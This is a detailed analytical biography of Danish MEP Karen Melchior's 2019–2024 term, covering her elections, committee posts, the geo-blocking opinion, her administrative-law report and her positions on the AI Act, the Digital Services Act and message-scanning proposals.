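# The political career of Karen Melchior, Danish Member of the European Parliament 2019–2024

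## From law and diplomacy to the European Parliament

Karen Melchior, born in Copenhagen in 1980, is a Danish lawyer and former diplomat who was a Member of the European Parliament from July 2019 to July 2024. She was elected for Radikale Venstre, the Danish Social Liberal Party, and sat with Renew Europe, the Parliament's liberal group. During her term, the European Union wrote much of its present law on digital technology, including the Digital Services Act, which sets duties for online platforms, and the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence. Melchior writes on her website that she worked on "every major piece of EU digital legislation" in those years, though "worked on" can mean anything from drafting a law to advising the people who draft it. Her term is of interest largely because it can show how involved one member from a small national party could become in laws of this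 size.

### Law, France and the foreign ministry

In *About Karen*, Melchior lists an MA in law and a Master of Public Administration from ENA, the school where France trained its senior civil servants. CEPS, the Brussels think tank where she became a senior adviser after her term, describes her French qualifications more precisely in *Karen Melchior*. CEPS lists a Master of Laws from the University of Copenhagen in 2005 and a joint programme, completed in 2009, that led to two separate awards. ENA gave her an international diploma in public administration, and the master's degree, in communication for public institutions, came from CELSA Paris-Sorbonne.

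By then she was already a diplomat. *Karen Melchior*, a short profile from the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung, the German Greens' political foundation, dates her diplomatic career from 2005 to 2017. Melchior's *Declaration of Members' Private Interests* (2023), the form on outside interests that MEPs sign for the Parliament, records that she left the Foreign Ministry on 1 March 2017, which matches the profile's end date.

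Melchior's own writing is the main source for her work in those years, and it deals mostly with one part of the job, the use of social media. Melchior (2012), in *eDiplomacy or Twiplomacy*, traces her interest in social media to early 2006, when she served on the crisis team that dealt with the protests over the Muhammad cartoons in the newspaper Jyllands-Posten. Many of the protests spread through mobile and digital networks that neither governments nor the traditional media controlled. In 2009 she compared how the British, French and Danish foreign services used social media, and concluded that the Danish one used it for single projects but not yet for its general communication. She advised colleagues to behave like members of a network by passing on other people's material and checking whether a source was reliable before repeating it. She thought a diplomat who only broadcast was using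 a social media page as if it were a website.

She tried this out at the Danish embassy in London, where she worked from 2009 to 2012. *Interview by diplomacy.edu about social media* gives her title as First Secretary. She later returned to a small episode there involving Marmite, a British yeast spread. On 24 May 2011 the Guardian reported that Denmark had banned it. There was no ban, as Melchior (2013) explains in *Social media work at an embassy*, but Danish law required sellers of foods with added vitamins to apply for permission first. A friend sent her the article on Twitter. The embassy asked Copenhagen for a statement the same day and had a spokesperson speaking publicly the next. She reasoned that a correction in the following day's paper would miss most of the people who had seen the story through a link, so the embassy had to respond where they had found it.

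It is hard to judge how well it worked. A few of the headlines she collected carried the Danish denial as early as 25 May, but others still referred to a ban in June. The case does show that at the time she was using the platforms and thinking about how to use them better, but not yet about regulating them.

In 2012 Melchior returned to the ministry in Copenhagen, and she wrote soon after the move that her new field was disarmament and non-proliferation. Digital law became her paid work only after she had left diplomacy. From August 2017 to December 2018 she was a civil servant at Styrelsen for Arbejdsmarked og Rekruttering, the Danish labour market agency, where she says she worked on data protection law and IT security. She had been campaigning on digital law for much longer than she worked there.

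### Three elections

Melchior says she decided to run for office in 2016 because of growing frustration with politics in Denmark and the EU, but her older posts show that she started earlier. On 24 April 2014 the newspaper Information published an article she signed as a candidate for the European Parliament for Radikale Venstre, and a group of volunteers had been planning her campaign since the autumn of 2013. The 2016 date may well be right for the later campaigns that won her two seats.

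Internet policy and digital rights, the subject of Melchior's later career, were already the main issue of her 2014 campaign. Her team of ten organisers and about fifty more loosely involved helpers said so in an advertisement for a volunteer campaign manager. She wrote often about net neutrality, the principle that network operators should treat all traffic alike, and argued that Europe's large telecoms companies would keep merging and try to divide the market between them. In the Information article, she addressed the dispute over child benefit for citizens of other EU countries, which then dominated Danish politics. She argued that the nationalist parties drawing support from it, such as France's Front National and Britain's UKIP, were a far greater danger than the benefit.

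Danish voters can vote for a party list as a whole or cast a preference vote for a named candidate. In 2014 all the parties listed their candidates side by side, so a party's seats went to its candidates with the most preference votes, whatever their place on the list. Melchior explained this to her readers and told them that all seven Radikale candidates had, in theory, the same chance. The party's lead candidate, Morten Helveg Petersen, a former member of the Danish parliament, took almost three quarters of the preference votes. Danmarks Statistik's *Valget til Europa-Parlamentet 25. maj 2014* (2014), the official count, lists him with 76,390 and Melchior second with 10,412. The party won one seat. Folketinget's *Europa-Parlamentsvalget den 25. maj 2014* (2014) confirms that Melchior's second place made her first alternate, who would take the seat if Petersen gave it up, but he did not.

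Melchior won her first elected office, a seat on Copenhagen's city council (the Borgerrepræsentation), in the municipal elections of 21 November 2017. She served from 1 January 2018 to 9 June 2019 and sat on the Social Committee and the Health and Care Committee. She kept her job at the labour market agency for the first year. She also declared a place on the international committee of Kommunernes Landsforening, the association of Danish municipalities, and a substitute seat in the Committee of the Regions, through which local and regional politicians advise the EU.

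Her own part in the council's decisions is difficult to make out, since council papers can list a party without naming any of its members. In 2018 Radikale Venstre moved that the city set a target for cutting food waste, and Københavns Kommune (2018) recorded the motion under the party's name alone. On 21 June that year the council adopted a motion to legalise swimming in the inner harbour. The party joined a Social Democratic remark that bathers' safety had to be considered too, and Københavns Kommune (2018) again named only the parties. These entries show what her party wanted in Copenhagen but almost nothing about Melchior herself, and both subjects lie some way from the work of her two committees.

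Melchior stood for the European Parliament again in May 2019, still concerned with digital law. Before the Parliament passed its copyright reform on 26 March, she urged that the compromise not take effect. She objected to two articles, one giving press publishers rights over the online use of their work and one making platforms responsible for what their users upload. She thought they would remove the strongest spur to innovation of the past thirty years and leave the real problems with the platforms unsolved.

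This time Radikale Venstre won 277,929 votes, or 10.07 per cent, and two seats, although its own votes were not enough for the second. The Ministry of Economic Affairs and the Interior's *The Danish members of the European Parliament are* lists the two members as Petersen and Melchior.

Denmark is a single constituency in European elections and allocates its seats by the d'Hondt method, which divides each vote total by 1, 2, 3 and so on and gives the seats to the highest results. Parties may pool their votes in an electoral alliance. The method is then used first to divide the seats between the alliances and any parties standing alone, and again to divide each alliance's seats between its partners. Radikale Venstre, with 277,929 votes, had allied with Alternativet, a small green party with 92,964, for a combined total of 370,893. According to Danmarks Statistik's *Opgørelse af Europa-Parlamentsvalget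 den 26. maj 2019* (2019), that total earned the fifth of Denmark's fourteen seats, and half of it, 185,447, earned the thirteenth. Within the alliance, Radikale Venstre's full total and half of it, 138,965, both exceeded Alternativet's total, so Radikale Venstre took both seats.

Without that alliance, the same votes would have given Radikale Venstre only one MEP. Half its vote, 138,965, was less than the 159,590 of the next alliance in line, that of the Social Democrats and the Socialist People's Party, which would have taken the last seat instead. This assumes that nobody would have voted differently, which is a large assumption. Radikale Venstre and its ally needed more than 319,180 votes between them to be sure of two seats, and Radikale Venstre alone fell about 41,000 short. The thirteenth seat was the last that Denmark could fill immediately, because the fourteenth had to wait until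 the United Kingdom left the EU.

The party again listed its candidates, now twenty, side by side, so preference votes decided who took its second seat. Petersen received 97,667 and Melchior 17,292, the figure she gives on her website. Nadeem Farooq was a distant third with 7,942. Melchior had also come second in 2014, but the party won a second seat only in 2019. Her personal support does not explain the change, since her vote grew by two thirds between the two elections while the party's grew by 87 per cent.

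### The Parliament she entered

Two members have little influence in a chamber of 751, or 705 after the United Kingdom left. MEPs therefore join political groups, alliances of members from several countries, and the groups share out speaking time, committee places and drafting work. Petersen and Melchior joined Renew Europe, which Melchior describes as the third-largest group. They sat there with the MEPs of Venstre, a rival party in Denmark. Membership of a group is separate from membership of a national party, and a party can expel an MEP or ask for a resignation but cannot take the seat back. When Melchior left Radikale Venstre in August 2022, she kept both her seat and her place in the group.

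Most of the detailed work on a law takes place in committees. Melchior was a full member of two, legal affairs (JURI) and women's rights and gender equality (FEMM), and a substitute on a third, internal market and consumer protection (IMCO). Substitutes may speak and table amendments, but they vote only when a full member of their group is away. Melchior was also Renew's coordinator in JURI. Each group has a coordinator in each committee, who leads its work there, negotiates with the other coordinators over which group will handle which law, assigns the group's share to its members and tries to get them to vote together. The post gave her a say over files she did not handle herself.

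With few exceptions, an EU law begins as a proposal from the European Commission, and the Parliament sends it to one committee, or sometimes to two jointly. The political group that gets the file appoints a rapporteur, who drafts the committee's amendments and leads the negotiations on them. The other groups appoint shadow rapporteurs to negotiate for their side. To win a majority, the rapporteur has to settle most of the text with the shadow rapporteurs before the vote, so a capable shadow rapporteur can get a good deal into a law that is credited to another member.

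Other committees with an interest in the subject can adopt an opinion, which is a set of amendments they recommend to the committee in charge. That committee need not follow it. An opinion has its own rapporteur and shadow rapporteurs, so an MEP who truthfully claims to have been rapporteur on a famous law may have drafted only a second committee's advice.

Once the full Parliament backs the committee's text, that text becomes its negotiating position. The Council, where the governments of the member states sit, adopts its own position, and both institutions must accept the same wording before it can become law. They usually agree on it in trilogues, which are closed meetings between negotiators for the Parliament, the Council and the Commission. The rapporteur of the committee in charge speaks for the Parliament there, with the shadow rapporteurs present, but the MEP who drafted another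 committee's opinion often does not take part. Parliament and Council then vote on the result. An amendment can therefore pass in an opinion but fail in the committee in charge, or pass in the full Parliament but be dropped in a trilogue.

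## Committee posts and the texts she drafted

Melchior kept the same main committee posts for her whole term. According to Parliament's record, she was a full member of JURI and FEMM and a substitute in IMCO from 2 July 2019 to 15 July 2024, with a formal renewal in January 2022, halfway through the term. She kept all three posts after leaving Radikale Venstre later that year. She was also a substitute on the Special Committee on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age from 14 September 2020 to 23 March 2022. Special committees are temporary and study a subject without writing law on it.

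She also sat on three of Parliament's delegations, which keep in contact with legislatures elsewhere. She was a full member of the delegation for Armenia, Azerbaijan and Georgia and of the delegation to Euronest, an assembly of MEPs and parliamentarians from the EU's eastern neighbours. She was a substitute on the delegation for Southeast Asia.

That record does not list coordinators, but Melchior mentioned her JURI post in an advertisement for a legal adviser to support her "work as a coordinator". The post probably mattered most when she assigned Renew's share of the files, since a coordinator can also take one on personally. JURI was in charge of few of the big digital laws of those years but gave opinions on many, and Melchior negotiated several of these for Renew, including the one on the AI Act. Being coordinator probably helped her get them, though nothing public shows how Renew divided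 its files. In FEMM she was deputy coordinator, which mostly means standing in for the coordinator.

### A law for the EU's own administration

The most substantial text Melchior drafted as rapporteur concerned how the EU's offices treat the people who deal with them. She told JURI on 27 June 2023, when presenting the draft, that it would give citizens a "minimum set of rights", according to Agence Europe's *Digitalisation and administrative law, Karen Melchior presents her draft report*.

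The EU has no general law of this kind. As Melchior set out in the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Digitalisation and Administrative Law* (2023), the rules are scattered across the treaties, court judgments, ordinary legislation and the institutions' internal codes of conduct. The codes differ and are not binding. Parliament cannot propose such a law itself, but the treaties let it ask the Commission to propose one, and the Commission must give reasons if it declines.

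Parliament had already called for a law on administrative procedure in 2013, and in 2016 it sent the Commission a complete draft. The Commission replied to the 2013 request that it would take stock of the existing rules and study their shortcomings. Melchior noted that ten years later Parliament had still not seen the results. The Commission had also said that any general law would have to take account of the many special rules for particular sectors. She answered that many member states have both, with a general law as the common framework. The Commission had also raised doubts about how far it could use Article 298, the treaty article on which such a law would rest, but by 2022 it had based two proposals on that article, covering information security and cybersecurity in the EU institutions.

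The main request was old, and Melchior's own contribution was largely the digital part. Under the text's proposals, people would have to give the EU's administration the same information only once, and they would always have an alternative on paper or in person, with a human being to contact. They could correct a mistake on a form without a penalty, and anyone affected by an algorithm's output would have a right to a personal explanation of it. Machine learning would be limited to handling data, such as turning speech or scanned pages into text, under human oversight.

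Open source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse, had a prominent place. The principle was "public money – public code", meaning that taxpayers should be able to inspect the programs they have paid for. The EU's administration would publish, under the EU's own open licence, the source code of software it developed for public administration. Where possible, it would also publish code written by outside companies it hired, and it would favour companies that agreed to this. Melchior also wanted the EU to press member states to do the same, perhaps by making it a condition of EU money for digital projects. Part of this was already policy, since the Commission's open source strategy for 2014 to 2017 had committed it to publishing its code.

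Members tabled 87 amendments to the draft in committee, according to Parltrack, a site that collects Parliament's data. JURI then adopted the report by 24 votes to none on 24 October 2023. The full Parliament followed on 22 November by 531 votes to 17, with 66 abstentions, according to the summary in the European Parliament's *Digitalisation and Administrative Law* (2023). Members risked little by voting for the report, since Parliament had backed its central demand before and the Commission could turn it down.

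Parliament wanted the proposal in time to adopt the law before the second half of the 2024–2029 term, which begins at about the start of 2027. There is no sign that the Commission has made one. Parltrack's December 2024 copy of the procedure file ends with Parliament's vote.

The European Ombudsman's office, which investigates complaints about the EU's administration, expanded its use of open source software, and in April 2024 Melchior voted to commend it for doing so. In her explanation of that vote, she wrote that this had been a key demand of her report and that she had shared the report with the Ombudsman, but she did not say that the report had led to the change.

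### Geo-blocking and the film industry

On the day JURI passed that report with no votes against, it nearly rejected another of Melchior's texts, an opinion on geo-blocking. Geo-blocking means refusing or changing an online service according to the customer's country, as when a video is unavailable where the viewer lives. An EU regulation has banned unjustified geo-blocking for most goods and services since December 2018, but it does not cover films, television or streamed sport.

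The exception exists because producers typically sell the rights to a film country by country, and a broadcaster that has paid for exclusive rights in Denmark does not want Danes to buy the film from a service in Sweden. In 2023 IMCO was preparing a report, led by the Polish MEP Beata Mazurek, on how the regulation was working, and Melchior drafted JURI's advice.

By her own account, her draft explored a way to end geo-blocking altogether. The opinion that JURI adopted, published as the European Parliament's *Implementation of the 2018 Geo-blocking Regulation in the digital single market* (2023), was mostly more cautious. JURI wanted licences to extend across a border to recognised minorities who speak the same language. Melchior's office gave the example of Belgium's German speakers, who used to watch German channels on television but are now blocked online. JURI also asked the Commission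 to explore how people who move permanently to another EU country could keep access to public media from their country of citizenship. But it accepted that country-by-country licensing would probably remain the main model, and described it as crucial to financing films.

In one paragraph, JURI went much further and asked for a law requiring commercial services that operate in several member states to sell any EU citizen access to the catalogue of whichever country that person chose. Such a law would probably leave little exclusivity. The request is hard to reconcile with JURI's promise elsewhere in the text not to question territorial licensing in general. Karen Melchior's *Victory! The European Parliament's Legal Affairs committee takes first steps* (2023), the press release her office put out that day, does not mention it.

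The opinion passed by 11 votes to 10, according to both the press release and the official roll call, which also lists three abstentions. Six of the 11 votes in favour came from the centre-right European People's Party. All five Social Democrats voted against, as did both Greens and the one member of the Left. Of the four Renew members who voted, two supported the opinion and two abstained, so Melchior had not united her own group behind her text, even though she was its coordinator. She is not listed among those voting on either this opinion or the administrative law report.

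In her press release, she blames the opposition on months of lobbying by the audiovisual sector, but that may be only part of the explanation. The Czech Pirate Marcel Kolaja, who sat with the Greens, wanted Parliament to call for an end to geo-blocking of online content. Some who voted no may have found the compromise too weak, though the roll call doesn't record their reasons.

The industry's own objection was about money. The day after, IMCO voted to bring films and television into the scope of the rules, and Advanced Television's *ACT condemns "irresponsible" EU watchdog vote* (2023) carried a response from the association of Europe's commercial broadcasters, which said that territorial exclusivity was central to how the whole sector paid for its work. The industry also warned that a ban would help American streaming companies. The likely reasoning is that if a film sold in one country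 is in effect on sale everywhere, buyers will want rights for the whole EU, which few European broadcasters can afford. JURI's opinion contains much the same prediction, citing a 2020 Commission review which found that wider rules could lead to more EU-wide exclusive licences. But the opinion treats this as a reason for change, because such licences would leave less reason to block viewers at borders. Wider rules could well reduce blocking and also price out most European broadcasters.

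Melchior argued from viewers' interests, asking why video on demand should stop at borders when broadcast signals and discs did not. She pointed to series such as Denmark's *Borgen* that had found audiences all over Europe. JURI added that people who cannot get a film legally may turn to pirated copies.

On 13 December 2023, the full Parliament adopted the resolution after a late amendment removed its call to end geo-blocking of films and television. The European Parliament's *Implementation of the 2018 Geoblocking Regulation in the Digital Single Market* (2023) gives the vote as 376 to 111, with 107 abstentions. The resolution was not a law, and the Commission could have ignored it even with the original wording, so Brussels Signal's *MEPs scupper geo-blocking film and TV streaming crackdown in last-minute reversal* (2023) was not strictly accurate in describing the outcome as the defeat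 of a ban. Still, Melchior had hoped her proposals would be the first steps towards gradual abolition, and Parliament had declined to ask for it.

Her concern for linguistic minorities survived in a milder form. JURI had written that people in border regions and linguistic minorities are "often" unable to get most content in their own languages. In the final resolution, as summarised in FUEN's *Minority interests taken into account in the European Parliament's report on geo-blocking* (2023), this happens only "sometimes". FUEN, which represents Europe's national minorities, still welcomed the passage. In September 2024, after her term had ended, IMCO's members again asked for the geo-blocking rules to cover films and television, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs want geo-blocking regulation to be revised*.

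### The other files

Melchior's second report as rapporteur, from June 2021, concerned charges for cross-border payments. It was a codification, which combines a law and its later amendments into one text. According to the summary in the European Parliament's *Cross-border payments in the Union. Codification* (2021), it did not change the law's substance. MEPs passed it by 670 votes to 1, with 22 abstentions. It was the only binding law for which she was Parliament's lead rapporteur.

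She also drafted two JURI opinions, both dated 30 November 2022, on the European single access point, a planned central source of public information about companies' finances and sustainability. One was on the Commission's proposed regulation to create the access point, and the other was on its proposed directive to adapt existing laws to it.

### Counting the work

*5 Years for an Open, Free Europe*, on Melchior's website, lists 261 proposals for resolutions, 142 contributions to plenary debates, 14 oral questions, and two reports and five opinions as rapporteur during her term. The same figures appear in Buhl & Rasmussen's *Parlamentariske Aktiviteter 2019-2024* (2024), a comparison of the 17 Danes who sat in Parliament at some point during the term. Buhl & Rasmussen, a data analysis firm, describes itself as independent of party interests and states that Melchior commissioned the study.

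The firm collected its data from Parliament's website in June and July 2024. It counted each type of activity without weighing one report or speech against another or adjusting for members who served only part of the term. Melchior's places in the table below come from those counts.

| Activity | Melchior | Place among 17 | Highest other Danish MEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals for resolutions | 261 | 1st | Nikolaj Villumsen, 56 |
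| Contributions to plenary debates | 142 | 1st | Christel Schaldemose, 97 |
| Oral questions | 14 | 1st | Marianne Vind, 13 |
| Opinions as rapporteur | 5 | 2nd | Morten Løkkegaard, 9 |
| Opinions as shadow rapporteur | 10 | Joint 3rd | Kira Marie Peter-Hansen, 42 |
| Reports as rapporteur | 2 | Joint 3rd | Kira Marie Peter-Hansen, 6 |
| Reports as shadow rapporteur | 9 | 6th | Kira Marie Peter-Hansen, 30 |

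She did best at the activities an MEP can do most often and less well at those that involve negotiating a text. She was far ahead on resolutions, but Buhl & Rasmussen note that she co-signed these proposals and that the great majority dealt with foreign affairs. Resolutions are generally not binding, and co-signing one can take very little work. Speaking in plenary takes more, but by then the committees have usually settled most of a law's wording.

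The firm also compared 19,276 roll-call votes and found that Melchior voted the same way as Morten Helveg Petersen, the other MEP elected for Radikale Venstre in 2019, 91 per cent of the time. Agreement fell to 71 per cent on employment and social affairs, where she was closer to the Greens than Petersen was. These figures give some indication of her politics, but even a record of voting with the winning side would not show that she had persuaded other MEPs.

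Even the counts of reports and opinions are a poor guide to influence. One of Melchior's two reports did not change the law, and two of her five opinions concern the same access point. Christel Schaldemose, a Danish Social Democrat, has only one report in the table, but it was Parliament's text on the Digital Services Act. The counts also don't show whether anyone accepted a member's proposals. The geo-blocking opinion would still count as one if the full Parliament had adopted every line.

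The firm notes that its study has no data on committee work, so the study doesn't cover what a coordinator does or most of what happens between a first draft and a compromise. It also leaves out smaller things, such as the trial of free period products that Parliament began in its visitors' toilets in 2023. Melchior describes the trial as her initiative, with support from colleagues in several groups.

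## What she sought in the AI Act and other digital laws

In *Five Years in the European Parliament*, Melchior argues that Europe can protect people's rights and encourage innovation at the same time. One of her examples is the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms. She says Spotify costs more on an iPhone because dominant platforms put their own interests first. A rule that restrains them therefore gives developers and customers more freedom.

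She published this retrospective after her term, and a closing note credits Claude, Anthropic's AI model, with the analysis and write-up. It is therefore a poor guide to how she put things at the time, but the argument is older. Parltrack's *15 Amendments of Karen MELCHIOR related to 2021/2046(INI)* shows that in June 2021 she proposed that the EU could lead the world through standards for "trustworthy AI". The AI Act was a harder test of the idea than the Digital Markets Act, because a duty that protects someone from an unfair automated decision can also cost a small developer money.

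### JURI's advice on the AI Act

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. It sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few, allows "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants, under strict conditions, requires openness about others, such as chatbots, and leaves most alone. IMCO and the civil liberties committee, LIBE, jointly led Parliament's work on it.

Melchior negotiated the Legal Affairs Committee's (JURI) opinion on the AI Act for Renew, but Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, drafted it. The European Parliament's *Opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* (2022) records that JURI adopted it on 5 September 2022 by 17 votes to 1, with Melchior in favour. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, opinion report by Axel Voss adopted by European Parliament committee* (2022) names only Voss. JURI was an "associated committee", which can oblige the committees in charge to accept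 its amendments on matters within its exclusive remit, so its amendments had a better chance of being accepted than those in most opinions.

JURI wanted the law to apply to open-source systems only once somebody put them into service or charged for them, including by selling technical support. Whoever did so would take on the legal duties. Melchior wrote in *AI Act*, her post on Parliament's vote of June 2023, that enthusiasts and individuals should not have to bear the burden of compliance. Neither the Commission's proposal nor the Council's position had a provision on open source, according to Open Future's *Undermining the foundation of open source AI?*, so the exemption came from Parliament. Open Future, which campaigns for open access to digital resources, still thought the version of it that the lead committees adopted in 2023 had too many exceptions.

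Article 2(12) of the law that the European Parliament (2024) approved on 13 March 2024 exempts open source systems unless they are high-risk, banned or subject to transparency duties. Article 53 exempts developers of open source general purpose models from some documentation duties, unless the model poses a "systemic risk". They must still publish a summary of their training data. Melchior's statement after the final vote that "we managed to exempt open-source artificial intelligence" is therefore too broad. The limits are reasonable, since a free program can reject a job applicant as unfairly as a commercial one.

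JURI also wanted a definition of general purpose AI, which Melchior presented as a way to tell businesses which rules applied to them. The definition she negotiated covered systems that their providers intended to perform generally applicable tasks, such as translation or answering questions. Open Future's *JURI opinion includes GPAI but exempts open source AI systems* (2022) notes that the opinion placed a limited set of duties on the original provider. ChatGPT appeared two months later, and the final law has a chapter on general purpose models. Unlike JURI's definition, Article 3(63) defines these models by the range of tasks they can perform, whatever their developers intended.

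JURI wanted the AI Act to exempt research, testing and development before a system's release, provided that the work respected fundamental rights. Article 2(8) of the final Act contains much the same exemption, though it does not cover tests in real-world conditions. Article 2(6) also exempts systems built solely for scientific research.

Melchior's best-supported claim, made in *Written explanations of vote*, is that she and her JURI colleagues "pioneered" the effort for a right to an explanation. The Commission had proposed no such right. JURI wanted anyone adversely affected by an AI-based decision to receive a "clear and meaningful explanation" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the decision's main parameters. Article 86 uses nearly the same words, with "elements" in place of "parameters", but it applies only to most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III,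 whereas JURI's version covered every AI system under the law. The similar wording is good evidence of the committee's influence, but it doesn't show how much was due to Melchior and how much to Voss.

The other rights fared less evenly:

- **Information.** Article 50 requires providers to make clear that a person is dealing with an AI system, and Article 26(11) requires organisations to tell people when they use a listed high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them. JURI had also wanted people to learn, where relevant, how to object.
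- **Complaint.** Under Article 85 anyone can complain to the supervising authority. JURI's six-month deadline for a decision is missing, and so is its separate right to take the authority to court.
- **Group action.** Article 110 lets consumer organisations bring collective cases under the Act, as JURI had asked.

In June 2023 Melchior wrote that almost all of JURI's key points had made it into Parliament's position. The summary in the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* gives her claim some support, as it includes the exemptions for research and open source and the same six general principles that JURI had listed. The principles later lost their own article and now appear only in the law's introductory recitals.

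### The bans

JURI's opinion did not change Article 5, the list of banned practices. Melchior says she tabled her own amendments to ban remote biometric identification, emotion recognition, predictive policing and biometric categorisation, which uses people's faces or bodies to sort them by traits such as race or religion.

Her group was also moving towards a ban on facial recognition in public spaces. Dragoș Tudorache, the Renew MEP who led LIBE's work on the AI Act, had earlier seen a legitimate role for the technology in policing. By autumn 2022 he backed the ban and said that most of the group did too, according to Biometric Update's *EU parliament majority now in favor of banning AI surveillance in public*. It is unclear whether Melchior influenced the change.

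Parliament adopted its position, which included all four bans, on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. Biometric Update's *EU Parliament approves AI Act amid heated biometrics debates* reported that the European People's Party had tried and failed to allow live facial recognition after terrorist attacks or in searches for missing people.

Melchior wanted two further bans, but neither got a majority. Before the vote, she had argued for both in *AI Act vote*. One was on behavioural recognition, which is meant to detect violent or suspicious conduct on camera. She wrote that it had reported hugs as assaults, and feared that the ban on emotion recognition would not cover it. The other was on using AI to profile migrants and asylum seekers, because she thought a human being should hear their accounts. She signed cross-party amendments on both. Amnesty International (2023) welcomed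 the vote on mass surveillance but criticised Parliament for falling short on migrants.

Most of the bans then shrank in the trilogues.

| Practice | Parliament's position, June 2023 | The 2024 law |
|---|---|---|
| Live remote biometric identification in public | Full ban | Article 5(1)(h): ban on police use, with exceptions |
| Emotion recognition | Ban in policing, border control, workplaces and education | Article 5(1)(f): ban in workplaces and education only, except for medical or safety reasons |
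| Predictive policing | Ban | Article 5(1)(d): ban on predicting a person's crimes solely from profiling or personality traits |
| Biometric categorisation | Ban where it uses sensitive traits | Article 5(1)(g): ban on inferring traits such as race or political opinions, with an exception for law enforcement |
| Behavioural recognition | No ban | No ban |
| AI in migration and asylum decisions | No general ban | Annex III, point 7: several uses allowed as high-risk |

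The AI Act's final rules on emotion recognition were furthest from what Melchior had told her readers. In 2023 she cited iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded project to test an AI lie detector on migrants at the border, and wrote that Parliament's decision would ensure people never faced such surveillance. Annex III of the final law classes lie detectors in migration and border control as high-risk, so authorities may use them if they meet the law's conditions and other law allows it.

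After the final vote on the AI Act, Melchior acknowledged that Parliament had failed to persuade governments to ban some uses, and said that those uses would all count as high-risk. That is true of emotion recognition and much of the migration software, but behavioural recognition has no entry of its own in Annex III, so a camera system that flags a suspected fight may fall outside the high-risk rules altogether.

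### Did Parliament close the loopholes?

Melchior has described the outcome on facial recognition in different ways. In June 2023 she wrote that Parliament had closed the loopholes in the Commission's proposal. This was fair for live identification, but AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decision-making, pointed out that Parliament would still have allowed searches of recorded footage under strong safeguards. After the trilogues, she wrote in her explanation of vote that Parliament had "partially banned" biometric mass surveillance. On a later page, also headed *AI Act*, she again writes that "we" closed the loopholes, this time because police must have a mandate and cannot track everyone indiscriminately.

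German Pirate Party MEP Patrick Breyer objected in *Pirates*, a press release from the day of the final vote, that Parliament had set out to ban biometric mass surveillance and ended up legitimising it. He called the Act an instruction manual for governments that want to introduce such surveillance. Amnesty International made a similar complaint about the trilogue deal in *EU*.

The text partly meets each side's demands. Police may use live identification to look for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and to find suspects in listed serious crimes. They may search only for particular people, and a court or independent authority must approve each use, although in an emergency they can start first and apply within 24 hours. A country must also pass a national law before its police can use these powers. Breyer's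 description of "ubiquitous" live surveillance omits many of these limits.

But the Commission's 2021 proposal already had similar exceptions and required prior approval. The mandate that Melchior cites as proof that Parliament closed the loopholes was therefore in the text she had said was full of them. The negotiators did tighten the conditions, such as by adding the 24-hour limit. They also added rules for recorded footage, but Article 26(10) lets police search it for a suspect in any criminal offence, however minor, which confirms one of Breyer's specific warnings. Of Melchior's own descriptions, only "partially banned" is accurate.

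### The final vote and the 2026 changes

Parliament approved the AI Act by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. The roll call in the European Parliament's *Minutes* (2024) lists Melchior in favour. She said the right to an explanation was her deciding reason. HowTheyVote's *Artificial Intelligence Act* shows that 79 of the other 88 Renew members who voted also supported the Act. Svenja Hahn, who had negotiated for Renew in IMCO and wanted a law friendlier to innovation, abstained. Breyer and the other Pirates voted against it because of surveillance.

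On the same day, she abstained on the European Media Freedom Act because it allowed governments to use spyware against journalists. She thought they would inevitably abuse such a power even "in limited contexts". That argument applies equally to limited exceptions for facial recognition, but she seems to have decided that the rest of the AI Act justified accepting them.

On 16 June 2026, after Melchior had left Parliament, MEPs adopted a package of amendments to the Act by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, as Ana Pisonero Hernández reported in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The package postpones the duties on high-risk systems to allow time for technical standards, and bans AI tools that produce fake nude images of people without their consent. The Council was due to give its formal approval on 29 June. The delay weakens one of Melchior's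 arguments for accepting the 2024 deal, since she had counted on strict high-risk rules for practices that Parliament could not get banned.

### The risks she named

Melchior argued for regulating AI because of the harm to people from systems already in use or close to it. She most often cited discrimination, for example by predictive policing tools that give wrong results based on skin colour. She also warned of surveillance, AI designed to manipulate people, and threats to democracy.

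Melchior did not mention loss of human control over AI, or any catastrophic risk, in her posts on the AI Act, her retrospective or her explanation of the final vote. She came closest with a general call for meaningful human oversight. When she wrote about general purpose AI, she welcomed a clear definition for businesses. However, Article 55 of the Act requires developers of the most capable general purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and recital 110 refers to problems of control and "alignment with human intent".

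### Platforms and the abuse of women

Melchior wanted the Digital Services Act to make platforms accountable to users for the content they removed. She said that removal "should not be by filters, but by a transparent process involving humans". Under the law, adopted in 2022, platforms must give reasons when they remove a post and cannot handle appeals with software alone, but they can still use filters to find and remove material.

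She also promoted the launch of the Tracking-free Ads Coalition, a group of MEPs who wanted stricter rules on advertising based on tracking people across the internet. The Digital Services Act bans ads targeted by profiling children or using sensitive data such as religion or health, but leaves most other tracking legal.

Her work in FEMM concerned the abuse of women online. She argued that acting against organised harassment protects free expression, because women who face it tend to stop speaking, and she rejected the common view that safety and free expression are opposed here. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess their effects on gender-based violence, which fits her argument but isn't evidence that she was responsible for the requirement.

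### Scanning private messages

Melchior fought hardest against the Commission's May 2022 proposal on child sexual abuse material, which critics call "chat control". It would have let authorities order messaging services to detect such material and attempts to groom children. This included services with end-to-end encryption, where only the sender and recipient can read a message.

Parliament's women's rights committee (FEMM) gave an opinion on the proposed regulation against child sexual abuse. The Swedish Social Democrat Heléne Fritzon drafted it, and Melchior negotiated for Renew. Parltrack's *Activities of Karen MELCHIOR related to 2022/0155(COD)* attributes 281 amendments to her. In *Dereliction of Duty*, Melchior argues that weaker encryption would expose women seeking abortions in countries such as Poland. She also warns that software looking for unknown images could flag nude pictures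 that teenage couples had shared willingly, and that Hungary might use grooming detection to keep LGBTQI+ children from information about sexuality. She wanted more prevention, education and support for victims. In a FEMM meeting on 24 May 2023, she said that flooding the police with false reports would not help children.

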